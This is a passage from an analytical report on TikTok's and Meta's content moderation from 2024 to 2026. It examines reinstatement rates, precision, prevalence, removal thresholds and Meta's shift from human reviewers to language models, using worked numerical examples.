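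### Did wrong removals increase?

When asked about its moderation, TikTok (2026) said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos removed in late 2025 and described this figure as "data about the accuracy of our moderation".

As with YouTube's reinstatements in 2020, TikTok's 5% reinstatement rate is closer to a minimum for its error rate. If TikTok restores only content it removed wrongly, the error rate is the reinstatement rate divided by the share of wrong removals it reverses. The 4.8% for late 2025 would then mean that 6% of removals were wrong if TikTok reversed 80% of its mistakes, and 24% if it reversed 20% of them. Nobody outside TikTok knows what share it reverses. These totals also leave out the number of appeals, so they can't be used to calculate an overturn rate.

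The trend is more useful. The reinstated share rose from 3.0% in spring 2024 to 4.8% at the end of 2025, while the automation share also mostly rose. If a stayed the same, wrong removals became about 60% more common. But TikTok could have made appeals easier or judged them more generously, which would raise a and produce the same increase without any loss of accuracy.

Some later figures are evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that each step towards automation brings more wrong removals. The reinstated share did not change in early 2026, when moderators' removals fell by three-quarters, and it then dropped to 3.3% as automation peaked. However, allAfrica describes the 6.3 million videos as reinstated "following successful appeals", whereas the summaries for the previous three quarters refer to further review. If those quarters also counted videos that TikTok restored without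 an appeal, part of the drop comes from a change of definition. Reinstatements also lag behind removals, and stricter handling of appeals would lower the share. For example, with 8% of removals wrong throughout, the share would fall from 4.8% to about 3.4% if TikTok reversed 42% of its mistakes instead of 60%.

TikTok's global totals are also hard to reconcile with its EU report, in which later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's software removed 339 million videos worldwide. At a 2.4% error rate, about 8 million of those removals would be wrong, but TikTok reinstated 17 million videos. Even if it reversed all 8 million, the other 9 million would have to come from the 41 million videos that moderators removed, so moderators would have been wrong 23% of the time. It is more likely that the software makes more mistakes outside the EU, or that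 TikTok's checks miss some mistakes that its appeals process finds.

### Did more violations stay up?

There is no equivalent of the reinstatement figure for missed violations. TikTok removed about 1.0% of uploaded videos in spring 2024 and 0.4% in spring 2026. Uploads more than doubled, from about 18 billion a quarter to 42.2 billion, while removals barely changed. At the 2024 rate, TikTok would have removed about 420 million videos in spring 2026 instead of 188 million.

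This could mean that TikTok now misses a great many violations. It could also mean that a smaller share of uploads now breaks the rules, for example because most of the growth came from harmless videos, or that TikTok changed its rules. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only with a random sample of the videos still online in each period.

The figures on speed do not settle the question either:

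- **Removal before any report.** The proactive rate rose from 99.0% in early 2025 to 99.5% in spring 2026. Combined with the totals, this means that the number of videos TikTok removed after a user report fell from about 2.1 million to 0.9 million. Software may have found the rest first, or TikTok may have acted on fewer valid reports.
- **Removal within 24 hours.** This fell from 94.4% to 92.7% between the first two quarters of 2026, so the number of videos that stayed up for more than a day rose by about a third, to nearly 14 million. That could reflect slower work or a search for older violations.
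- **Removal before any view.** In TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024), the company said that it removed "the vast majority" of violating videos without a single view. Business Quest gives a rate of 92.9% for Kenya in spring 2025. One country in one quarter can't show what happened worldwide across the cuts.

All these rates exclude violations that TikTok never found. They would look the same if moderators used to catch a few million of the most harmful videos each quarter and nobody caught them now.

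### The moderators' case

In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, says that moderators "protect the public" from what automated systems miss. People removed up to 34 million videos a quarter in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many of those videos the software would catch today.

The CWU disputes that AI is doing the work alone. John Chadfield, its technology officer, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that behind the AI was "the very human exploitation of content moderators in the Global South". The evidence on this is mixed, since the global figures show both automation and outsourcing. Chadfield also called it short-sighted to treat safety staff as disposable.

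The cuts also set off disputes about how TikTok treated its staff. London employees were already organising a union in October 2024, and moderators who lost their jobs after the August 2025 announcement accused the company of trying to stop staff from unionising, which it denied. Moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over plans to replace them with AI and contractors. The Straits Times reported that an employee of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, described guards in Kuala Lumpur escorting people out three at a time in July 2026.

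British MPs asked TikTok how it could be sure that the London cuts would not make users less safe. TikTok has publicly defended each round of cuts in much the same way, saying that it is strengthening its "global operating model" for moderation and that its technology keeps improving. It also says that it spent more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024 and planned to spend at least as much the next year. A steady budget is a fair reply to the charge that TikTok has stopped caring about safety, but spending, like the automation share, is a poor measure of accuracy. To answer the MPs convincingly, TikTok would need to compare error rates before and after the cuts on random samples of British videos, including videos it left up.

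### Sparing people the worst material

The best argument for automation, apart from cost, is that moderation harms many of the people who do it. The content Ouazar describes moderators reviewing includes child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism, self-harm and animal abuse. In 2022 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that trauma was widespread among Teleperformance's moderators in Colombia and that their psychological support was inadequate. It also found demanding or impossible targets, pay deductions and extensive surveillance.

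Automation may have spared moderators from watching many violating videos. If moderators watched every video they removed, they watched nearly 30 million fewer violating videos in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier. Each remaining moderator probably sees fewer too. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell by 41% over roughly the same period, and if its worldwide staff fell by as much, each moderator removed about three-quarters fewer videos. These estimates exclude what moderators see in appeals and in videos they decide to leave up.

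Cutting moderation jobs spares people from watching disturbing videos only when software takes over the work. When TikTok moves the work to a contractor, other people watch the videos, often for less money. A company could also protect its moderators without dismissing them, by keeping the same number of people and having each watch less. Dismissal can also cause worry about money, as it did for one British moderator who faced redundancy in 2024 and feared being unable to pay the rent.

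Meta, which was cutting its own moderation staff, has faced the same argument. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who complains that critics object to human moderation because it traumatizes moderators, and to AI moderation because it eliminates jobs and accountability. Heer agrees that both have serious problems but blames Meta for building platforms too large for either to manage.

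## 2025: Meta demands more confidence before it removes posts

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts and require more confidence that a post broke its rules before removing it. YouTube had made the opposite choice in 2020, when it accepted more wrong removals to miss fewer violations. Meta's slogan was "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", but Information Age quotes Mark Zuckerberg as acknowledging that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for taking down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

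According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. If Meta removed two million pieces a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 daily mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks.

Some of the mistakes affected people the rules were meant to protect. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that the old system had affected Jewish users trying to argue against antisemitism, Shepparton News reported.

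### Higher thresholds and fewer searches

Meta kept automated detection for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it mostly waited for a user to report a post before acting. It also audited its automated systems, turned off error-prone ones while it worked on them, and raised the thresholds of others. Some posts now had to go through several layers of review before Meta removed them. Teenagers kept more protection, since Meta continued to look for bullying and hide it from them.

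Raising the removal threshold and waiting for reports need different justifications. If moderators are reliable, the review band runs from r/M to 1 − r/F, where F is the loss from a wrong removal, M the loss from a missed violation and r the cost of a review. A company that becomes more worried about wrong removals has a higher F, so it should raise the upper limit. But F doesn't appear in the lower limit, so this worry doesn't justify waiting for reports instead of sending uncertain posts to moderators. To justify that, the company would have to think that missed violations matter less than it had assumed, or that reviews cost more.

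In the earlier example, where F = 10, M = 20 and r = 1, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.90. If F doubles, the upper limit rises to 0.95 and moderators see more posts. If M also falls to 2, the lower limit rises to 0.50, and moderators no longer see the many posts that score between 0.05 and 0.50.

A user report can bring some of those posts back into the band. Suppose a post scores 0.30, and users are five times as likely to report a violation as an innocent post. By Bayes' rule, a report raises the probability of a violation to 0.68, which is well inside the band. Waiting for reports is therefore a sensible way to save review capacity if people report violations. But victims of bullying may have to report the abuse themselves. According to SMEX (2025), a digital rights group in Lebanon, the Oversight Board asked Meta to improve its enforcement in such cases.

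Meta loosened some of its rules at the same time. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* lists "immigrants are criminals" and "trans people don't exist" among the statements Meta now allows. Looser rules would reduce removals even if the thresholds had stayed the same, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the thresholds.

A platform can also make wrong removals less harmful instead of less common. In the first half of 2025, Meta let more users clear a first minor strike by completing a short course on the rules, and it cancelled more than two million strikes this way, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Nearly half of the users who answered a question about whether they had known the rule said they hadn't. If a wrong removal harms the post's author less, F falls, which would justify a lower threshold.

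### A year of falling mistakes

Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. In its second-quarter report, it said they had fallen by more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Meta didn't explain this figure, but it presumably compared the number of mistakes in a recent week with the number in a week before the changes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Meta hadn't explained the 50% figure either.

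In the third quarter, Meta published worldwide precision for the first time, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted, which is a much easier standard to meet. A platform that removed 0.2% of posts, half of them wrongly, would have a precision of 50% but would have wrongly removed only 0.1% of all posts.

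Meta still made many mistakes. Nightingale (2025), in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. She describes this as a drastic decrease since January, but Meta's earlier reductions were for the United States alone, and it had published no worldwide count for comparison. The December estimate can't serve as one because it excluded large spam attacks and gave the number of removals only as "millions".

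Meta said its error rate stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, except that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for "a very brief period". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) doesn't give the dates of the bug or the number of posts affected. If the bug doubled the third quarter's daily rate for a week, it would have added about four million wrong removals but raised the quarterly total by only 8%, so a failure of that size can easily go unnoticed in a quarterly average.

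Precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

### How Meta measures precision

To estimate precision, Meta samples the posts it has acted on, and people label each sampled post as a violation or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta expresses the sampling uncertainty as a 95% confidence range.

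Meta's *Precision* (2025) has a wording error in its worked example, which assumes a precision of 98% to 99% but describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 posts as "incorrectly identified as violating". The rest of the explanation shows that the word should be "correctly".

This method is much better evidence than an overturn rate because it doesn't depend on who appeals. But labellers make mistakes too, and when most removals are correct, random mistakes lower the measured precision. Suppose 95% of removals are correct, and labellers misjudge 5% of the correct removals and 5% of the incorrect ones. They would mislabel 4.75% of the sample as incorrect removals and only 0.25% as correct ones, so measured precision would be 90.5%. With a second labeller and a tiebreaker, it would be 94.3%, as long as their errors were independent.

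Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the labellers misread a political cartoon in the same way as the moderator who removed it, the mistake counts as a correct removal.

Meta says the measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions, so it leaves some out. It also counts every mistake equally, whether the post was a news report with a million views or a comment that nobody read. It samples only posts that Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure missed violations, and turning off a bad classifier improves precision even if nothing replaces it.

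Spam makes the overall figure hard to interpret. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Meta therefore doesn't calculate its number of wrong removals from overall precision. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it measures precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals of that type and adds up the results:

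wrong removals = N₁(1 − P₁) + N₂(1 − P₂) + …

Here N is the number of removals and P is the precision for each type. If a type has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader category.

The published total is consistent with very different error rates for posts removed for reasons other than spam. Facebook's 36.5 million wrong removals, at a precision of 90%, imply about 365 million removals. Suppose 300 million of these posts were removed as spam. If Meta was right about 95% of them, 15 million of the mistakes were spam removals, and the other 21.5 million were a third of the remaining 65 million removals. If Meta was right about 90% of the spam removals, 10% of the remaining removals were wrong. Meta's method gives it separate estimates for at least the larger types of violation, but its third-quarter announcement gave only one figure for each platform.

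### How much of the improvement came from removing less?

The number of mistaken removals is the total number of removals multiplied by the error rate, so a platform can reduce its mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if it becomes no more accurate. SMEX and Social Media Today (2025) both argued that this partly explained Meta's figures.

Suppose 15 of every 100 removals in December 2024 were mistakes, which is the middle of Meta's estimate. A 75% fall in mistakes would leave 3.75. The next table shows how many removals that number of mistakes implies at different error rates after the change.

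| Error rate after the change | Removals | Correct removals | Change from the original 85 correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (no better) | 25 | 21 | −64 |
| 10% | 38 | 34 | −51 |
| 5% | 75 | 71 | −14 |
| 3.75% | 100 | 96 | +11 |

If the error rate was 10%, which is close to Meta's worldwide figure for later in the year, Meta would have cut removals by 62%. That cut alone would have reduced mistakes by 62%, and better accuracy would account for the rest of the 75% fall. Meta would also have given up about 51 correct removals to avoid about 11 wrong ones. If the 51 violations stayed up, that is a good trade only if a wrong removal is at least 4.6 times as bad as a missed violation.

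Removals fell a great deal, though the size of the drop varied by type of violation. The next table combines figures from Engadget, Information Age and EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

| Posts acted on | Earlier quarter | Later quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct, Facebook | 5.8 million (late 2024) | 3.4 million (early 2025) | −41% |
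| Hateful conduct, Facebook | 5.8 million (late 2024) | 1.2 million (third quarter of 2025) | −79% |
| Hateful conduct, Instagram | 7.4 million (late 2024) | 2 million (third quarter of 2025) | −73% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million (early 2024) | 5.1 million (early 2025) | −35% |
| Spam, Facebook | 730 million (late 2024) | 366 million (early 2025) | −50% |

For hateful conduct on Facebook, the drop in removals would have cut mistakes by 79% even if Meta's accuracy had not improved. For bullying, removals fell by 35%, so Meta could halve its mistakes only by also lowering the error rate, for example from 15% to 11.5%. The spam figure exaggerates the trend because spam removals were unusually high in late 2024. Compared with early 2024, spam removals fell by only 16%.

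These comparisons are rough because the removal figures are worldwide and divided by type, while the 50% and 75% reductions cover all types in the United States. Still, they suggest that much of the improvement came from removing less content. Accuracy probably improved somewhat too, because raising the threshold first leaves up the posts the classifier was least certain about, such as the news report in the earlier example of ten invented posts.

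User reports replaced few of the lost removals. From the six months before the change to the six months after, automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while what Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) calls user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. The totals evidently leave out spam. Facebook was already receiving millions of reports a week in 2018, so the user-report figures are probably counts of posts that Meta acted on after a report. If so, the increase made up for about 3% of the lost automated removals. Even if half of the lost removals had been mistakes, the increase would have made up for only about 6% of the rest, though some of the posts left up no longer broke a rule.

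The same figures imply that the proactive rate fell from 92% to 83%. Meta had deliberately stopped acting on some of what its classifiers found, so the drop doesn't show that they became worse at recognising violations.

A report also helps only if the reviewer makes the right decision. In *Letter to Meta*, US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) wrote that their staff had found many blatantly antisemitic posts that Meta had reviewed twice after reports and left up both times. They asked why Meta had stopped removing such posts automatically even though it said that AI detected violations more accurately than users did. Their examples are not a random sample, so they can't show how often this happened.

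### Did people see more violations?

Meta's main evidence that the changes did little harm is that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation in 2025. On Facebook, bullying rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more. Meta gave a different explanation almost every time it changed.

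| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | higher, figure not given in the announcement | the changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | mostly new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
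| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to proactive detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Meta acknowledged in two consecutive quarters that reducing wrong removals had let people see more graphic content. In the second quarter it took further measures to limit the increase, including better guidance on enforcement. Meta credited the drop in late 2025 to changes in detection, which also suggests that automated detection affects what people see.

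The labelling explanation for the third quarter is plausible. Violations are so rare that small changes in labellers' judgment can have a large effect on measured prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.10% and labellers wrongly mark one in 2,000 innocent views as violations, measured prevalence rises to about 0.15%. Better training could also lead labellers to notice violations they used to miss, in which case the earlier figures were too low.

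Meta could measure this effect by having its newly trained labellers review a sample from before the change. Its announcements don't mention such a test, and no law requires one, because Meta publishes the enforcement report voluntarily (Maynard, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*). Without the test, outsiders can't tell how much of the third-quarter rise was real.

SMEX objected that Meta was now measuring the prevalence of hateful conduct under looser rules. Suppose 10 in 10,000 views are of hateful posts, and new rules allow the posts behind four of those views. Reported prevalence falls to 6 in 10,000, although people see the same posts as before. If views of the posts that still break the rules then grow by two-thirds, reported prevalence returns to 10 in 10,000, and the company can truthfully call it stable. The objection is weaker for bullying and graphic content, which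 fall under separate policies from the hate speech rules that Meta rewrote.

Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* reported that Good told the royal commission roughly 0.02% of content was hateful conduct. But Meta doesn't track hateful conduct by the group it targets, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism*. A sharp rise in abuse of one small group would therefore not be visible in Meta's data.

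### Abuse of members of Congress

On 9 June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, published *Safety Off*, an outside test of whether Meta was missing more violations. Its researchers collected nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and the six months after the policy change. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, classified the comments, and people checked the results.

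Many outlets reported that violent threats quadrupled. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) adds that abusive comments of all kinds rose from 24,000 to 78,000. However, Ynet reports that the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments. The table's rates are based on these totals.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
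|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 109 | 139 |

The rate of threats and hateful comments rose by about 70%, while bullying grew only as fast as the total number of comments. Part of the increase in numbers was unrelated to thresholds, because Meta had also begun to recommend more political content, which brought more people to politicians' pages. The number of threats still matters more than the rate to a lawmaker deciding whether to hold a public meeting.

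Ynet reported that the classification was about 79% accurate. The figure probably describes the comments that the models flagged, which would mean that about 16,000 of the 78,000 were false alarms. It can hardly describe all 5.6 million comments, because the models flagged so few that a 21% error rate would require them to have missed more than a million abusive ones. False alarms would not affect the growth rates if their share was the same in both periods.

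The timing is a bigger problem because the first six months included a presidential election and the second began just before Donald Trump returned to office, so people may have written more threats regardless of what Meta did. If CCDH collected all the comments at once, Meta also had more time to remove the older ones, which would exaggerate the increase. Comparing the same politicians' comments on a platform that had not changed its rules would have helped separate these causes.

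Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". A spokesman also said the company could not address the report's claims because it had not received the report before publication, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynet, citing WIRED, reports that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance and chose not to discuss them. It also reports that many of the highlighted comments disappeared from Facebook shortly before the report came out.

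Meta's figure and CCDH's can both be right, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Hateful conduct made up about 0.5% of the comments CCDH studied after the change, more than 25 times the 0.02% Good gave for all of Meta's content. The two measures use different definitions and units, but a gap this large suggests that the average is a poor guide to what these politicians receive.

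The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) had found a similar pattern a year earlier. It collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025 and scored them with its own antisemitism classifier and a Google toxicity classifier. Antisemitic comments rose from an average of 6.5 a day before 4 February to nearly 30 a day afterwards, The Jerusalem Post reported.

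The jump began four weeks after Meta's announcement, on the day Trump proposed an American takeover of Gaza. That proposal could have brought many more comments about Israel to these pages. According to JNS, Meta called ADL's method flawed and said that all but one of the examples in its report would also have been within the rules before January. If so, most of the examples show how permissive Meta's rules already were, not violations that its new thresholds let through.

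## 2025 to 2026: language models take over review work at Meta

In the same months that Meta raised its removal thresholds, it began using large language models to judge posts that moderators would otherwise have reviewed. Its earlier classifiers scored posts, and people decided the uncertain cases. A language model can decide those cases using the written rule, the post and its context.

Meta says these models make fewer errors than the people they replace. But it has published most of its results as percentages relative to its reviewers, without the underlying error rates.

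### From clearing queues to replacing reviewers

In May 2025 Meta said it was testing language models that it had trained on its Community Standards, the rules for Facebook and Instagram. It said the models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it didn't name. Meta also used them to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule.

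Clearing a queue in this way can cause missed violations but not wrong removals, since the model never removes anything. Suppose 250 of 1,000 queued posts are violations, and the model clears 500 posts, five of which are violations. Moderators then find the other 245 in half the time. If they spend the time saved on 500 posts they would not otherwise have reached, and 10% of those are violations, they find 50 more. Moderators still review 1,000 posts, and the platform catches 45 more violations overall.

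By December 2025 Meta had changed its plan and said it would move to more advanced models over the next few years, "requiring less human review in areas that can be easily automated". In one test, the newest models detected fake celebrity accounts better than both Meta's existing automation and its reviewers.

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators. It would use the models for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

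Three months later, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. They would handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper had four sources and the plan also covered advertising, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. That article dates the replacement to 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, a date that fits poorly with Meta's own timetable.

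The reported half is a share of requests for human review, not of all moderation decisions, most of which software already made. At the 2021 rate of two million reviews a day, it would be about a million. The 90% target applies only to some types of content. Meta's November statement to the Guardian, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), didn't update either figure.

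The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, and heise reports that they believed the main motive was to pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this and says it wants better quality. Dismissing reviewers alone could hardly save that much. Meta had about 15,000 of them in 2023, so saving $2 billion would require saving more than $130,000 per reviewer. The estimate probably includes other work, such as checking ads.

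### Tests before deployment

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the conditions a model must meet before it makes real decisions. Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and checks them against accuracy benchmarks. It switches to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only if the model has consistently done better than the existing systems in all its tests. After that, staff keep monitoring the model's accuracy and can adjust the model.

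These are sensible conditions, but Meta hasn't published the benchmarks. If it treats the experienced reviewers' verdicts as the right answers, the test won't reveal mistakes the model shares with them.

Meta says the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any language when needed. This could help users whose language has few moderators, since even a mediocre reviewer may be better than none. But testing is also hardest in those languages. Meta has only one Maltese moderator, for example, so unless it hires more Maltese speakers for the tests, it has hardly anyone who could notice that a model had misread a Maltese insult.

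According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Appeals are a good source of hard cases, but users contest only some removals, and they rarely appeal when their own rule-breaking posts are left up. As models take over the reviews, there will also be fewer new human decisions to train on.

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work, and by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A threshold that works for one model can be badly wrong for another. In Hu's benchmark, the correction each model's scores needed varied more than threefold.

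Meta reserves some work for people, who write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on reports to law enforcement and appeals against disabled accounts. In one of the two announcements from March, people make "the final decision" on those appeals, but in the other they "play a key role" in it, which would allow a model to reject some appeals on its own.

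Platforms have good reason to treat accounts differently from posts, because both kinds of error can be very harmful. A person who wrongly loses an account can lose a business or years of photographs, and a missed violation can let someone who exploits children keep an account. If both errors are ten times as harmful as in the earlier example (F = 100 and M = 200) and a review by a perfect moderator still costs 1, the review band runs from 0.005 to 0.99, so people should check almost every case.

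### The early results

In Meta's results for adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

If the model caught twice as many violations as the reviewers in the same set of posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, possibly because the rules were unusually hard to apply or because they had too little time. But the model may have checked many more posts than the reviewers did, in which case it could have caught twice as many violations without judging any single post better. Meta hasn't published the number of posts or how it chose them.

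The 60% is just as hard to interpret, because a "rate of mistakes" can be a share of removals or a share of innocent posts. If it is a share of removals, suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly. A model that doubles correct removals from 80 to 160 and cuts the error rate from 20% to 8% will remove about 14 posts wrongly, which is 30% fewer, not 60%. If the rate is a share of the innocent posts judged, and the model judges ten times as many of them as the reviewers did, wrong removals quadruple despite the 60% lower rate.

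Meta's other early results mostly concern fraud:

- **Stolen logins.** One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, which no review team had caught before. Meta doesn't give the number of attempts that still succeeded, or the number of genuine messages that the system blocked.
- **Impersonation.** User reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. This is better evidence than a model's own count, because it comes from users. However, a system that also deleted fan pages and parodies would reduce the reports too.
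- **Scam ads.** A model recognised a fake sports shop from its real logo, very low prices and suspicious web address. In a broader test, it reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

The 7% figure is perhaps the most informative of these numbers because it comes from wider use and measures what people saw. It is far smaller than the gains in the narrower tests.

Meta also describes how AI stopped a hacker who had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer who saw only one of these actions would probably find it harmless. Software can plausibly do better here because it can combine many signals quickly, but the example isn't evidence that a language model can recognize a reclaimed slur.

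### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's broadest claim is that language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures for the Financial Times' June 2026 report. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, repeated them in July, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). In November Meta attributed the same figures to "the latest tests". Either new tests produced identical results or Meta was repeating the old results, which may date from before the switch to Muse Spark.

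Without absolute rates, a 10% rise in violations found could be a small improvement or a very large one. The table is based on the assumption that people and models judged the same posts.

| Violations that people caught | Violations that models caught | Change in missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | −10% |
| 80% | 88% | −40% |
| 90% | 99% | −90% |

Meta's November statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests that the 13% covers wrong removals. If 10% of the reviewers' removals were wrong, the models' error rate would be 8.7%, and if 30% were wrong, it would be about 26%.

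The models' results also depend on which people they are compared with. It is easier to outperform a contractor who has a few seconds per post than an experienced specialist, and easier to outperform one reviewer than several. A model that is wrong 8.7% of the time does better than a single reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, but much worse than a majority vote of three such reviewers if their errors are independent.

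The average error rate can also fall while some users are treated worse. Suppose reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts in every language, while the model is wrong about 7% of posts in widely used languages, which make up 80% of the total, and 15.5% of the rest. The model's average error rate would be 8.7%, so Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even though speakers of the smaller languages faced 55% more. Tonneau and colleagues' results for eight languages suggest that this is a practical risk.

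Even if the 13% figure holds everywhere, it is a weaker reason to replace reviewers than the lower cost. The next table uses the earlier formula for reviewers who make mistakes, with F = 10 and M = 20. The costs are invented.

| Reviewer | Cost of a review | Error rate | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 1 | 10% | 0.11 to 0.73 |
| Model that is only more accurate | 1 | 8.7% | 0.10 to 0.75 |
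| Model that is only cheaper | 0.05 | 10% | 0.06 to 0.81 |
| Model that is both | 0.05 | 8.7% | 0.05 to 0.84 |

The band widens mainly because of the lower cost and only slightly because of the greater accuracy. A platform that used some of the savings to review more posts could reduce errors of both kinds.

But a low cost can also justify using a less accurate reviewer. For a post with a 50% chance of being a violation, the moderator in the table has an expected cost of 2.5, including the harm from mistakes. The cheap model's expected cost would be lower even if it were wrong 16% of the time. So a company has an incentive to switch well before its models are as accurate as its staff, and outsiders have reason to ask for the error rates.

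### Precision and prevalence in 2026

In its enforcement report for the first half of 2026, Meta put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. In the third quarter of 2025, the figures were "more than" 90% and 87%. The share of wrong removals on Instagram may have fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%, while Facebook's hardly changed.

These averages are a poor measure of the language models' decisions, because human reviewers were responsible for only a small part of all removals. At two million reviews a day, half of Meta's human reviews would be about 90 million a quarter. If 25% of those led to a removal, that would be about 22 million removals, whereas the figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply roughly 490 million on the two platforms together. If the error rate for the 22 million doubled from 10% to 20%, overall precision would fall by less than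 half a percentage point. To show how accurate the models are, Meta would have to publish precision separately for the decisions that models took over from people.

Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation, with two exceptions.

| Prevalence, share of views | Late 2025 | April to June 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | language models closed gaps in enforcement |
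| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | real-world events |

The drop in nudity is the best published evidence that language models reduce missed violations. The drop is large, nearly 30%, and is in what people saw rather than in how many posts Meta removed. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram. Wars and attacks can cause such a rise, but so can weaker enforcement, and prevalence alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

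In March 2026 Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Until then, people had labelled the samples of views. If a model now labels some of them, part of the drop in nudity could come from the change in how prevalence is measured.

Suppose 0.10% of views are of nudity that breaks the rules, and human labellers recognise all of it. A model that recognises only 70% would report 0.07%, even if nothing had been removed. A model that detects more violations than people did would raise the figure. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in how its reviewers were trained and worked.

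If Meta uses similar models to enforce its rules and to measure prevalence, both may miss the same coded insult, and it will appear in neither the removals nor the prevalence estimate. Meta could guard against this by having people label a random part of each sample and publishing their results alongside the models'.

### Cuts at contractors and inside Meta

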